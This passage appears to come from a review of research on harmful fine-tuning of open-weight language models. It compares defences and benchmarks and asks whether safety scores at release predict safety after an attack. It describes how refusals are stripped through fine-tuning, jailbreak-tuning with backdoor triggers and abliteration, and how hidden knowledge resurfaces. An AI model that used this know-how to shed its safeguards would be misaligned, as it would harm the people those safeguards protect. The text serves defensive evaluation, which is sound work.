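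There is also an argument that refusal is especially easy to remove, because safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer. The survey credits Xiangyu Qi and co-authors with identifying how much these tokens matter for whether a reply is safe. The title of their 2024 paper is *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. A language model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it:

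log p(answer | request) = Σ log p(tokenₜ | request, earlier tokens)

A reply that opens with an apology will probably continue as a refusal. But if safety training has changed little beyond the first few words of replies, a reply that starts without refusing will continue much as it would have in a model without safety training.

Suppose a harmful answer has 200 tokens, each with a loss of 1.0, and safety training raises the loss of the first three to 6.0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The chance that the model opens with those three tokens falls from about 5% to e⁻¹⁸, less than one in 50 million. A test at release would find the model almost perfectly safe. But the average loss over the whole answer has risen only from 1.0 to 1.075, and an attacker has to undo the change at only three positions.

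This may also help explain Booster's low starting value. Booster hardly ever gives an unsafe answer, yet its harmful loss is only 1.736, barely above where it began. That would make sense if its refusals depended on a few opening tokens. The Booster paper reports only average losses, so this is speculation. If it is right, shallow safety isn't always fragile, because Booster's harmful loss fell slowly under attack.

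### Scores that bunch together

Even if safety before an attack were closely related to safety afterwards, a study could miss the relationship if its models all scored about the same either before or after the attack.

Before an attack, nearly every model is close to perfect. This is a floor effect, since harmfulness scores can't go below zero. The Booster paper has an example with Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. The control has ordinary safety training, and RepNoise is a defence that turns the model's internal representations of harmful text into noise. The scores are the percentage of replies to 1,000 harmful requests that an automated classifier judged unsafe:

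| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended control | 1.5% | 64.3% |
| RepNoise | 0.9% | 63.6% |
| Vaccine | 0.6% | 45.0% |
| Booster | 0.7% | 11.2% |

The baseline gains of Vaccine and Booster differ by one reply in 1,000, while their post-attack gains are 19.3 and 53.1 percentage points. The two orders have a rank correlation of 0.8, but chance alone would produce a correlation at least that high one time in six, because four of the 24 possible orders of four models agree at least this well.

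Noise makes this worse. Statisticians call the share of variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences its reliability, and unreliable scores weaken correlations in a known way:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability before × reliability after)

If we treat the 1,000 requests as independent draws, chance accounts for more than half of the variance among the four scores before the attack, and their reliability is about 0.44. Even if the true correlation were perfect, the measured correlation would then average about 0.66. Four scores are too few to estimate this reduction precisely, but it is clearly not small. It is larger if developers discard every defence that does poorly before an attack, because the remaining defences differ even less.

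After a strong enough attack, scores can also bunch at the high end, a ceiling effect. In another experiment, the Booster researchers fine-tuned models protected by Vaccine, Booster or both on data that was 10% harmful. With 500 fine-tuning examples, the share of unsafe responses was 27.7% for Vaccine, 12.2% for Booster and 6.0% for both. With 2,500 examples, the shares were 75.7%, 71.8% and 68.7%, narrowing the range from 21.7 points to 7.0. The practical ceiling seems to be well below 100%. In a related test, the undefended control's score rose by 10.1 points when the dataset grew from 1,500 examples to 2,000, but by only 1.3 points when it grew from 2,000 to 2,500.

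A weak correlation could therefore mean that safety at release is a poor predictor of safety after an attack, or that the scores varied too little for the study to detect a connection. Readers can't tell which without seeing how widely the scores are spread before and after the attack.

### When the first score should predict the second

The approximation implies that the order at release survives a sufficiently weak attack. For two models A and B, where A starts safer but has the steeper slope, the lines cross at

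s* = (L0 of A − L0 of B) / (‖g‖² of A − ‖g‖² of B)

The model that started safer is still safer below s*. If it also has the gentler slope, the two models' safety curves never cross, at least while the approximation holds. Defences that work in similar ways might have similar slopes, so the order at release should predict the order after fine-tuning better among them than across different kinds of defence.

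Fine-tuning on harmless data can be the weakest case. After training on SST2 with no harmful examples, all five methods in the main Booster comparison gave unsafe replies between 0.9% and 1.9% of the time. Good safety at release correctly predicted good safety afterwards, but it could hardly have predicted which method would be best, because all the scores were still near zero. A developer also can't assume that a small dataset makes an attack weak, since ten examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The outcome depends on how s compares with s*, and s* depends on slopes that the developer may not know.

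Safety before an attack should also predict safety afterwards when the model never learned the dangerous knowledge. In that case k is close to zero, and removing refusals exposes nothing. The attacker has to teach the model the subject, which takes suitable data and far more training than removing refusals. An attacker with a large enough budget could do this, but Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who can spend a significant fraction of the original training cost, since they could train their own model without safeguards. The hacking tasks that gpt-oss-120b failed both before and after OpenAI's attack fit this pattern. Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge by filtering dangerous text out of its training data.

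It is hard to tell whether the knowledge is really absent. Llama 3 with only TAR's initial safeguard scored 27.3% on the biosecurity questions, little better than guessing, and would have looked like a model that had never learned the subject. After the attacks, it averaged 61.6%.

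## Experiments on defences that train models to refuse

Akram and colleagues found that defences can look identical at release and still differ after an attack. They tested Vaccine, Booster and a combination of the two, VaccineBooster, on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Vaccine trains a model to stay safe when its internal representations shift, and Booster penalises the model for how much it would learn from a harmful training step. They gave each version three passes of safety training on 5,000 requests paired with refusals, then fine-tuned it on 500 examples, all harmful. They sent each model the same ten harmful requests before and after this attack.

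| Defence | Refusals before | Refusals after | Moderation score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine alone | 100% | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster alone | 100% | 50% | 0.401 |
| Both (VaccineBooster) | 100% | 20% | 0.315 |

The moderation score comes from an OpenAI service that rates a text from 0 to 1 in several categories of harm. Akram and colleagues took the highest rating for each reply and averaged these ratings over the ten replies. A lower score means safer replies.

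The refusal rates before the attack could not have predicted any difference between the three models after it, because all three had the same rate. After the attack, Booster alone refused most often, but the combination produced the least harmful text, so which model looks safest depends on the measure. The refusal rate counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot" or "illegal", whatever else it says. The moderation score rates the text but does not measure whether it would help anyone. A model that answered every request vaguely would do badly on refusals and well on moderation, and neither measure would show how usable its answers were.

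The study also has a keyword score, which adds ten points for each different word in a reply from a list that includes "weapon", "illegal" and "harm". By this measure, the attack made two of the three models safer. The combination fell from 24 to 20 and Booster from 27 to 19, while Vaccine stayed at 26. But refusals often contain words like "harmful" and "illegal", so the score tends to fall as refusals disappear. Akram and colleagues give an example of a proper refusal that scores 30 and point out that a dangerous answer with none of the listed words would score 0. They therefore use the moderation score as their main measure of content, but they collected it only after the attack, so only the refusal rate can be used to compare the models before and after.

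With ten requests, one reply moves that rate by ten percentage points. Akram and colleagues did not fix the random seed, and they ran each configuration once except the default combination, which they trained and tested twice. The second time, it kept 40% of its refusals instead of 20%, which cut Booster's lead over it from three replies to one. They say neither lead is statistically significant.

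Their other experiments make the disagreement between the two measures a little more believable. They ran the combination eight times, using seven different settings and repeating one. It refused between 20% and 40% of the requests and had moderation scores between 0.221 and 0.362. Booster on its own refused more often than any of those eight runs, yet had a worse moderation score than any of them. But Booster's figures come from a single run, and if it had refused one fewer request, it would only have tied with the run that refused most often.

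A more basic problem is that the study has no undefended control. Refusals fell by 50 points for Booster, 70 for Vaccine and 80 for the combination. These drops measure attack damage, and neither a baseline gain nor a post-attack gain can be calculated from them. The study doesn't rule out that Llama 2 with ordinary safety training would also have kept half its refusals.

### What defence papers report

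Two other papers from 2026, *Antibody* and *Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues), have controls and much larger tests, but they concentrate on safety after fine-tuning. Both concern a provider that fine-tunes models for its customers.

Antibody starts with an alignment-stage defence closely related to Booster. Then, while the customer's training runs, it compares how likely the model finds the answer in each training example with how likely it finds a standard refusal:

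r = log [ p(answer | request) / p(refusal | request) ]

Examples with a low r get little weight in the update. If the model is already more likely to refuse a request than comply, it learns little from an example of compliance with that request. This design is therefore unusual in that a firm tendency to refuse before the attack should directly help the model stay safe during it.

The defence in *Jailbreak to Protect* does almost the opposite. The provider attaches a removable LoRA module that makes the model comply with harmful requests, and trains the customer's module on top of it. Since the model already gives harmful answers, the customer's module learns little from harmful examples. The provider then removes the jailbreaking module and merges in one that strengthens refusal. Like Antibody's weighting, this defence can't protect a downloaded model.

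The table compares the three papers. Except for the refusal rates, the scores are the percentage of replies that an automated classifier judged harmful, and they come from each paper's default attack.

| | Akram and colleagues | *Antibody* | Ham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety before the attack | Yes | No | For some models, in an appendix |
| Undefended control | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attack strengths | One | Harmful share from 0 to 25%, several training lengths and learning rates | Harmful share from 0 to 100%, 500 to 2,500 examples |
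| Repeated runs | One configuration, twice | Three for most results, averages only | Three for the main comparison, with spreads |
| Score before | 100% refusals | – | 19.2% harmful |
| Score after, defended | 20% to 50% refusals | 1.2% harmful | 8.4% harmful |
| Score after, undefended | – | 23.9% harmful | 75.2% harmful |

The papers that introduced Booster and TAR give scores before and after an attack alongside an undefended control, so reporting both is feasible. One reason to omit the pre-attack score may be that a defence that acts only during or after the customer's training always has a baseline gain of zero, so measuring the original model can seem unnecessary.

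### What the first score adds

In their appendix, Ham and colleagues list a "Base" score of 19.2% for Llama 3 Instruct with 8 billion parameters, apparently from before any customer fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful and the rest school maths problems. The score rose to 75.2% without a defence but fell to 8.4% with the full defence. With the full defence, the model was therefore safer after the attack than before it, and the attack damage was minus 10.8 points.

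Resistance to the attack can't explain that result, since perfect resistance would only have kept the score at 19.2%. With just the temporary jailbreak, the model scored 18.0%, so that part of the defence seems to have prevented essentially all of the damage. Adding the refusal module then made the model safer than the original. A reader who saw only 75.2%, 18.0% and 8.4%, without the original model's 19.2%, might credit the whole improvement to resistance.

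The same appendix has more direct evidence on whether a model's safety score before fine-tuning predicts its score after. It tests a version of Llama 3 hardened with ReFAT, an extra round of training against jailbreaks. With no further defence, this version scored 16.2% before fine-tuning and 74.0% after. Compared with ordinary Llama 3, it was 3.0 points safer before fine-tuning and 1.2 points safer after. It also solved fewer of the maths problems before fine-tuning, 40.2% against 62.8%. A version hardened with another method, LAT, also scored 74.0% after fine-tuning, but the appendix doesn't give its safety score before.

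ReFAT's three-point safety gain at release nearly vanished after the attack. However, one pair of models with such a small initial gain is too little to support a general claim, and ReFAT was designed to resist jailbreak prompts rather than harmful fine-tuning. The appendix also includes a model that was safer both before and after the attack, Llama 2 Chat 13B, which went from 6.4% to 33.2%. It differs from Llama 3 in too many ways to attribute its greater safety to a particular defence.

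### The order changes with the strength of the attack

*Antibody* has the most useful data on attack strength. Its researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on 1,000 examples, mostly maths problems, and varied the share of harmful ones. They then sent the model 699 harmful requests. The comparison includes Lisa, a fine-tuning-stage defence that alternates between the customer's data and safety examples. These are the percentages of harmful replies, averaged over three runs:

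| Harmful share of the data | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended control | 2.1 | 10.7 | 15.6 | 19.1 | 23.9 | 27.9 |
| Vaccine | 1.3 | 7.2 | 13.1 | 19.6 | 23.6 | 29.3 |
| Booster | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 9.1 | 13.5 |
| Lisa | 1.0 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Antibody | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Vaccine beats the control when up to 10% of the data is harmful, and has no clear advantage after that. Booster is ahead of Lisa at 5% and 10% and behind it from 15% onwards. A paper with a single attack would have reported just one of these orders, and readers would have had no way of knowing that it depended on the harmful share. (Some of the gaps are small, and without the spread between runs it is hard to say exactly where the lines cross.)

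The models in the first column had already been trained on harmless data, so these are not scores from before fine-tuning. They still show that a safe-looking result can be a poor guide to safety after harmful fine-tuning, because Vaccine and Booster differ there by less than one reply in 699 but by almost 16 points at 25%.

The amount of data matters at least as much. With the harmful share fixed at 20%, Booster's score was 1.6% after 500 examples, 9.1% after 1,000, 31.8% after 1,500 and 44.5% after 2,500. The paper's comparisons use 1,000 examples by default, just before the score rises most steeply.

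An experiment on one component of Antibody shows how testing with only one number of examples can mislead. The component trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step. Adding it to Booster improved the score from 9.1% to 5.3% with 1,000 examples, but worsened it from 44.5% to 48.5% with 2,500. The researchers say they designed the component to work with Antibody's weighting, not alone, and with the weighting it helped on all three tasks they tried.

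Antibody's score starts to climb sharply once the learning rate reaches about ten times the default, which the paper lists as a limitation. Antibody also did worse than Lisa when the harmless part of the data consisted of general instructions and training ran longer. It gave harmful replies 24.2% of the time, compared with 11.4% for Lisa, although that comparison comes from a single run.

A single run is an unreliable measure of some defences. Ham and colleagues tested Antidote, which repairs a model after fine-tuning by removing weights that it identifies as harmful. With 30% harmful data, it scored an average of 45.4% ± 19.8 points over three runs. Two other repair methods, Panacea and Safe LoRA, scored 47.4% ± 18.1 and 31.7% ± 0.8. A single run could therefore have put Antidote well behind Safe LoRA or ahead of it.

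### The model and its starting state matter too

Li and colleagues tested attacks and defences from different phases of fine-tuning under one protocol. They concluded that how well a defence works depends jointly on the model's architecture and whether the model had already received safety training. They also found that defences built for one phase rarely stop attacks from another. For example, a defence that only checks the customer's data may not stop an attacker who tampers with the model before fine-tuning.

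Lisa's results in the other two papers fit the first conclusion. In both, most of the harmless data was maths problems:

| Source | Model | Undefended control | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Antibody*, 20% harmful | Llama 2, 7B | 23.9% | 5.9% |
| | Qwen 2, 7B | 14.5% | 3.9% |
| | Gemma 2, 9B | 32.1% | 13.0% |
| Ham and colleagues, 10% harmful | Llama 3, 8B | 75.2% | 26.8% |
| | Qwen 3, 4B | 72.2% | 22.6% |
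| | Gemma 2, 9B | 59.1% | 7.7% |

Lisa performs worst on Gemma 2 in *Antibody* and best on it in Ham and colleagues' paper. The reversal remains after allowing for the different controls, since Lisa's score is 41% of the control's in *Antibody* and 13% in the other paper. One likely reason is that the *Antibody* researchers did the safety training themselves, while Ham and colleagues started from a version that Google had already trained to follow instructions and refuse. But the papers also used different safety data and training settings, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the reversal.

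The harmless part of the data also matters. When *Antibody* replaced the maths problems with film-review sentences, Lisa's score on Llama 2 rose from 5.9% to 22.9% and the control's rose from 23.9% to 36.3%. Lisa therefore removed about three quarters of the harmful replies with the maths problems, but little more than a third with the film reviews.

A defence's results also depend on its own settings. Lisa has a penalty that keeps the weights from moving too far, and Ham and colleagues tried five strengths for it. The scores ranged from 26.8% to 73.6%, compared with 75.2% with no defence. The researchers used the best strength when comparing Lisa with other defences, which made the comparison fair, because a weak penalty could have made Lisa look ineffective.

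### When the defender also picks the attack

A controlled before-and-after test can show that a defence reduced harm under a particular attack, but not that it would hold against someone who looks for its weaknesses. The attackers in these papers made little effort to find such weaknesses. Akram and colleagues say that their attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. The other two papers vary the attack, but mostly in a few fixed ways.

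The developers also have good reason to keep improving a defence until it passes their own test, which makes the resulting score an optimistic guide to how it will perform against other attacks. Antibody and the temporary jailbreak each have the lowest average harmfulness in their own paper's main comparison. Older defences often do worse when a rival paper tests them. In the Booster paper's test on Gemma 2, Vaccine's harmfulness score was 19.3 points below the control's. In *Antibody*, averaged over three tasks on a model of the same family and size, it was 9.6 points above the control's, so using Vaccine was worse than using no defence.

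The harmful data may be part of the explanation. *Antibody* reports that some earlier work, including Booster, used overlapping data for safety training, attack and test, and it uses three separate sets to avoid this. Overlap can make a defence look better than it is, because the model has already trained on some of the material used to attack and test it. Ham and colleagues went further and took the provider's harmful examples from a different collection than the attacker's. In that test, Booster scored 58.1% and Vaccine 60.9%. They suggest that such defences overfit to the provider's examples. This is plausible, but they give no result for the same model without a defence, so the size of any remaining benefit is unknown.

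Combining the scores from all these papers would give a nearly meaningless estimate of how well safety before an attack predicts safety after it. Many of the scores before the attack are missing, the judges and attacks differ, and a model that looks safer in one paper may have faced easier questions. A useful estimate needs many defences that start from the same model and go through the same attacks, preferably tested by someone other than their developers.

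## Experiments on removing dangerous knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) comes close to making the comparison that the refusal experiments lack, but for defences that remove dangerous knowledge. The researchers run the same attacks on several defended models and an undefended control, all with the same architecture. Safety here means lacking hazardous knowledge, so they test the models for it with the biology part of WMDP instead of counting refusals.

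A low exam score can mean that the model lacks the knowledge, so an attacker has to teach it. It can also mean that the knowledge is still in the weights but the model doesn't use it when answering, so the attacker only has to bring it back.

### Unlearning and filtering

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. The developer trains the model further on text about the dangerous subject and text about harmless ones, so that it gets worse at the dangerous subject but stays as good at the others. Circuit breaking, which did best against tampering in an earlier benchmark by Che and colleagues, changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. The training leaves the activations for harmless text unchanged and turns those for dangerous text at right angles to their original direction, which should scramble whatever they encoded.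 A developer can add latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations to draw out the unwanted answers and trains the model not to give them.

With filtering, the developer removes text on the dangerous subject from the pretraining data before training the model. This can't help a model that already exists, and testing a new filter properly means training a model from scratch.

By 2024, researchers had good reason to suspect that unlearning mostly hides knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues list nine studies in which fine-tuning undid safeguards within several hundred steps. Among them are *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* by Hu and colleagues, and *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by Deeb and Roger. They also cite Deeb and Roger for evidence that fine-tuning with no hostile purpose can undo a safeguard. More recently, Russinovich's *Fool's Gold* (2026)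 gives the ease of recovering knowledge as a reason not to attempt unlearning at all.

If a model's exam score recovers within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, this suggests that the knowledge was hidden rather than removed, because that seems too little training to teach a subject. But the model may have learned the answers from the attacker's data. Fine-tuning on text unrelated to the subject is a cleaner test, because if the score still recovers, the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

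### The models and the filter

O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material with more science. The filtered models differ from the unfiltered one only in their data, so the unfiltered model is a proper undefended control. None of the models was trained as a chatbot, so refusals don't complicate the results.

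The filter flags every document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178 that are typical of papers on biological threats. The strong filter discards all flagged documents, which removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the later material. The weak filter does the same for the web text, but in the later material a small classifier checks the flagged documents and keeps those it classifies as harmless, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. The word list is deliberately crude, and on labelled test documents it caught 98% of the threat-related ones, but roughly half of everything it flagged was harmless. Even with the classifier, filtering adds less than 1% to the computation used for training.

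For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, with and without latent adversarial training. They left out TAR because it takes a lot of compute, is delicate, and had resisted fine-tuning poorly in earlier tests.

A model can do well on WMDP's biology questions without knowing biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three language models scored between 50% and 55% without seeing the questions. The researchers dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly this way, which left 868. They also made a cloze version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the four options together. Instead, the tester computes the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. Random guessing scores about 25% on either version.

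The filtered models might also have scored lower only because filtering removed exam-style text, leaving them less familiar with the format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the control and the weakly filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both gained about two percentage points, and the gap of nearly ten points between them remained.

### Same score before, different score after

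*deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, a page by EleutherAI, the research organisation that led the project, lists the scores before any attack. In the first two columns, lower scores are safer. The third column is the average score on four tests of general ability.

| Version | Multiple choice | Cloze | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered (control) | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
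| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Circuit breaking | 29.49% | 29.09% | 54.11% |
| Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training | 27.42% | 24.44% | 56.43% |

On the cloze test, the strong filter and the combined unlearning method both score 24.44% (263 correct answers out of 1,076), about the same as guessing. Each has a baseline gain of 11.9 points over the control, so this evidence gives no basis for choosing between them.

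The researchers then fine-tuned every model on a collection of biology papers, for up to about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The exam questions came from the same kind of papers, so this fine-tuning in effect trained the models for the exam. The researchers attacked each model four times, twice by updating all its weights and twice with LoRA.

EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance* reports that the model with circuit breaking returned to the control's level after only minor tampering. The filtered models also improved on the exam but still scored noticeably below the control. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models were the most resistant to fine-tuning on both versions of the exam, and that they withstood more than ten times as much of it as the unlearning methods. They plot the scores during the attack as curves, which show the order of the models clearly but the size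 of the gaps only roughly.

On the multiple-choice version, the scores before the attack were misleading. The two unlearned models scored 4.5 to 8 points lower than the two filtered ones, which made them look safer, but they were less safe after the attack. A developer who chose the model with the lowest score at release would have chosen one whose protection soon disappeared under attack.

This is strong evidence that defences with equal scores before an attack can have different outcomes after it, but weaker evidence about how often they do. The two filters are similar, as are the two unlearning methods, so the study effectively makes one comparison, between two kinds of defence. It can't show whether a lower score before the attack predicts a lower score afterwards within either kind.

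The fine-tuning on unrelated text explains the separation. O'Brien and colleagues repeated the attack with WikiText, a collection of general encyclopedia articles, in place of the biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, with or without latent adversarial training, while the filtered models' scores did not change. One could object that an encyclopedia contains some biology, but the filtered models read the same articles and learned nothing useful for the exam from them. The unlearned models must therefore have had the answers all along. (The same may be true of TAR's initial safeguard, although the attacks on it did include relevant data.)

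### When the refusals go but the answers are wrong

An attack can remove a model's refusals without giving the attacker much that works. In *Fool's Gold*, Mark Russinovich of Microsoft leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model and assumes that someone will strip out its refusals. He trains the model to respond to that by giving fluent answers with a critical mistake in them. The first stage of training has three terms:

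minimise over θ: − log p(wrong answer | request ; attack(θ)) − log p(refusal | request ; θ) + 2 × drift(θ)

The first term makes wrong answers likely at the attacked weights, much as TAR optimises a model's behaviour after a simulated attack. The second keeps refusals likely at the released weights. Drift measures how far the model's responses to harmless requests have moved from those of the original model. A second stage samples answers from the attacked model and trains it to prefer the flawed ones.

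The attack in the main tests is abliteration, so these are not results of harmful fine-tuning. They are still useful here because they show several measures disagreeing about the same attacked model. This is Qwen3-14B, with and without the defence:

| After abliteration | Defended | Undefended |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 13% | 17% |
| StrongREJECT score | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Replies with a fatal flaw | 91% | 32% |
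| Share of critical elements correct | 0.163 | 0.516 |

The first three rows come from the same 50 requests, and the last comes from a separate test. A fatal flaw means the judge, GPT-4.1, expects the procedure to fail as written. The critical elements are the details that a procedure needs to get right, usually four or five of them.

The defended model stated fewer than a third as many of the critical elements correctly as the undefended model. Refusal rates don't show this benefit, since the defended model refused slightly less often. StrongREJECT scores barely show it either, because a confident mistake can be both specific and convincing. Both models' shares of correct elements are probably underestimates, because the judge compared answers with a single reference procedure, and an audit found that about 40% of the supposed failures it checked were coherent alternatives. That rate was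 similar across models, so this is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

Before the attack, the released models' refusal rates were within 0.02 of the originals', and their WMDP scores had not fallen by more than noise. The baseline gain was therefore about zero on both measures, and a developer who screened defences by baseline gain would also have rejected this one.

Russinovich also fine-tuned the abliterated Qwen3-14B, which brings the work closer to harmful fine-tuning. After 3,000 steps on harmless examples, the share of replies with a fatal flaw fell from 83.4% to 42.4%, but the share of correct elements barely changed, from 0.163 to 0.160, because the model had replaced wrong details with omissions and vague wording. Again, two reasonable measures of harm gave different results, since only the first suggested a recovery.

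Fine-tuning on 100 unchecked harmful answers from another model was much more effective. It raised the defended model's share of correct elements to 0.380, compared with 0.379 for the undefended model after the same fine-tuning, so the defence gave no benefit on this measure after the attack. However, this fine-tuning lowered the undefended model's score, which had been 0.526 in that experiment. An attacker with an undefended model would have skipped it, so in that sense the defence still hindered the attacker. When Russinovich made the training answers false on purpose, both models ended near 0.15, so the content of the attacker's data mattered more than the starting model.

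Other results also show limits to the protection. Combining 64 answers per request recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the 24 requests tested on Qwen3-14B, but for 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. A human expert confirmed 85.7% of the fatal flaws in a sample, but also found flaws in many answers that the judge had passed. Correcting for the judge's errors roughly halves the estimated benefit. A wrong procedure can also be dangerous. In one audit, 6.9% of the defended model's outputs could have increased the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. Russinovich has not released the defended models, so outsiders can't yet repeat the attacks on them.

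### When a low score carries over

A model that scores low on the exam before an attack should still score low afterwards if it lacks the knowledge and the attacker has no good source for it. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia text was such a case, and the filtered models fully resisted it. They only partly resisted the attack with biology papers, because those papers supplied the knowledge that the filter had removed.

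The length of the attack probably doesn't limit attackers. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two high-end processors for their 10,000 steps, and they concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They think a lack of good data is more likely to limit attackers. Building the WMDP datasets and exams cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect than this fairly harmless substitute. This is plausible, but they also say that the relationship between the effort put into such data and the damage it does is poorly understood.

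How much text the developer removes also matters. An extra-weak filter, which removed only 0.94% of the web documents and 2.02% of the later material, left the cloze score at 29.37%, compared with 24.44% for the strong filter. OpenAI halved the biology text in some of gpt-oss's training data, but this seems to have achieved little, and it may have failed because too much of the text remained. Knowing that a developer filtered the data is therefore of little use without the exam scores and the results of an attack.

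A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models were close to guessing without the summary, but did nearly as well as the control with it. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this improvement, but no combination of defences worked when the models were fine-tuned and then given the summary with each question. Many models can now search the web, so testing them without summaries may not reflect the situation of most attackers. But someone who can already find the right paper may not gain much from the model.

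Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. The researchers attacked models that another group had trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They speculate that a model needs precise facts to help with a biological weapon, but not to be abusive or try to comply with a harmful request. If so, a low toxicity score is less likely to last through fine-tuning than a low score on a biology exam, even when both come from filtering.

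These results come from small models and one subject. The control's cloze score was 36.34%, which corresponds to knowing about 15% of the answers if we assume that a model answers correctly when it knows the answer and guesses otherwise. The experiment therefore compared models within a range of only about 11 points above guessing. A larger model might work out missing facts from the ordinary biology that a filter leaves in, and O'Brien and colleagues call for experiments at other scales. They tested only with exam questions, and they note that a stronger attack than theirs might recover more. They have since published the work at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed conference, but they both developed the filter and chose the attacks used to test it.

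## Benchmarks that attack many models in the same way

Most teams that develop defences also choose the attacks on them, so results from different teams are hard to compare. *SafeTuneBed* reports that more than 60% of 24 recent defences were tested on a combination of datasets that no other team used. A benchmark instead applies the same attacks and tests to every model. Hossain and colleagues expanded SafeTuneBed into TamperBench, which they published at the data-mining conference KDD 2026.

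### Forty tries for each attack

TamperBench's main comparison covers 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from families such as Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral. They include base models, which have only learned to continue text, and post-trained models, which have also learned to follow instructions and, in many cases, to refuse harmful requests. Five of the post-trained models are versions of Llama 3 Instruct 8B with a defence, and TamperBench uses the weights that each defence's developers released.

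Six of the nine attacks are forms of harmful fine-tuning. The scores are StrongREJECT scores after the attack, averaged over the 21 models:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | Adds a jailbreak to the harmful examples that plays one of the model's aims against another | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | Updates every weight on harmful examples | 0.82 |
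| LoRA fine-tuning | Updates a small set of added weights on harmful examples | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | Adds a trigger phrase to the harmful examples | 0.79 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style | Adds instructions about the style of the answer | 0.76 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | Uses harmful examples in French | 0.76 |

Two more attacks fine-tune the model on harmless text from books, to imitate a developer who weakens safety by accident. The last attack adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model and leaves the weights unchanged.

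A model can seem to resist an attack only because the attacker chose poor training settings. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran a hyperparameter sweep of 40 tries for each model and attack, using software that picked the next settings based on earlier results. They kept the try with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by at most 10%. They skipped the sweep only for the attack on the prompt's representation, because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. The sweeps for the other eight attacks took 6,720 runs in total.

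The limit on lost utility changes the results considerably. Without it, the strongest full fine-tuning attack on Qwen3-8B cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. But the researchers used only 140 MMLU-Pro questions. A model that starts at 40% exceeds the limit if it answers six fewer questions correctly after the attack, so some exclusions must be due to chance.

Every one of the 21 models had a worst-case score, meaning its highest score after any of the attacks, above 0.74.

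### Unequal before the attack, almost equal after it

The benchmark's clearest test of prediction is its comparison of two versions of Mistral 7B. Before the attacks, the base version had a harmfulness score of 0.31 and the post-trained version 0.64. After the attacks, the worst-case scores of all the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including these two, were between 0.86 and 0.90. The gap between the two versions shrank from 0.33 to at most 0.04, so choosing the base version for its lower score would have given almost no extra protection against an attacker.

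The base version's low score had little to do with safety. Of the ten pre-attack replies that Hossain and colleagues read, only one was a refusal, while four were incoherent and five answered directly. After LoRA fine-tuning, nine out of ten answered directly and none were incoherent. The attack had apparently taught the model to answer questions, which it had not done reliably before. So although the low score in the Mistral pair disappeared under attack, this does not show that a defence failed.

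Because of the ceiling effect, the scores after the attack are also too close together to show much about how the models rank. Averages over the harmful attacks are just as close, at 0.82 to 0.85. The benchmark shows that, with an attack budget this large, knowing a model's score at release hardly helps to predict its worst-case score. A guess of 0.88 would be within 0.02 of that score for every undefended model of this size. A rank correlation across all 21 models would be better evidence about ranking, but Hossain and colleagues give figures for too few models in their text to calculate one.

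Models usually learn to refuse during post-training, so if those refusals survived an attack, post-trained models should end up safer than their base versions. In the Qwen3 family, they were slightly safer. Post-trained Qwen3-4B had an average harmfulness of 0.76 after the harmful attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base version, and its worst case was 0.85 compared with 0.89. But in the Llama family, the post-trained models ended up more harmful than the base ones, clearly so at 1 billion parameters and only slightly at 3 and 8 billion.

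### Fewer refusals or better answers

Splitting the StrongREJECT score into its ratings for refusal, specificity and convincingness helps to explain why the two families differ. These are averages after the harmful attacks, with the last two ratings on their original scale from 1 to 5:

| Model | Requests refused | Specificity | Convincingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 9% | 4.76 | 4.65 |
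| Qwen3-4B, post-trained | 15% | 4.60 | 4.51 |
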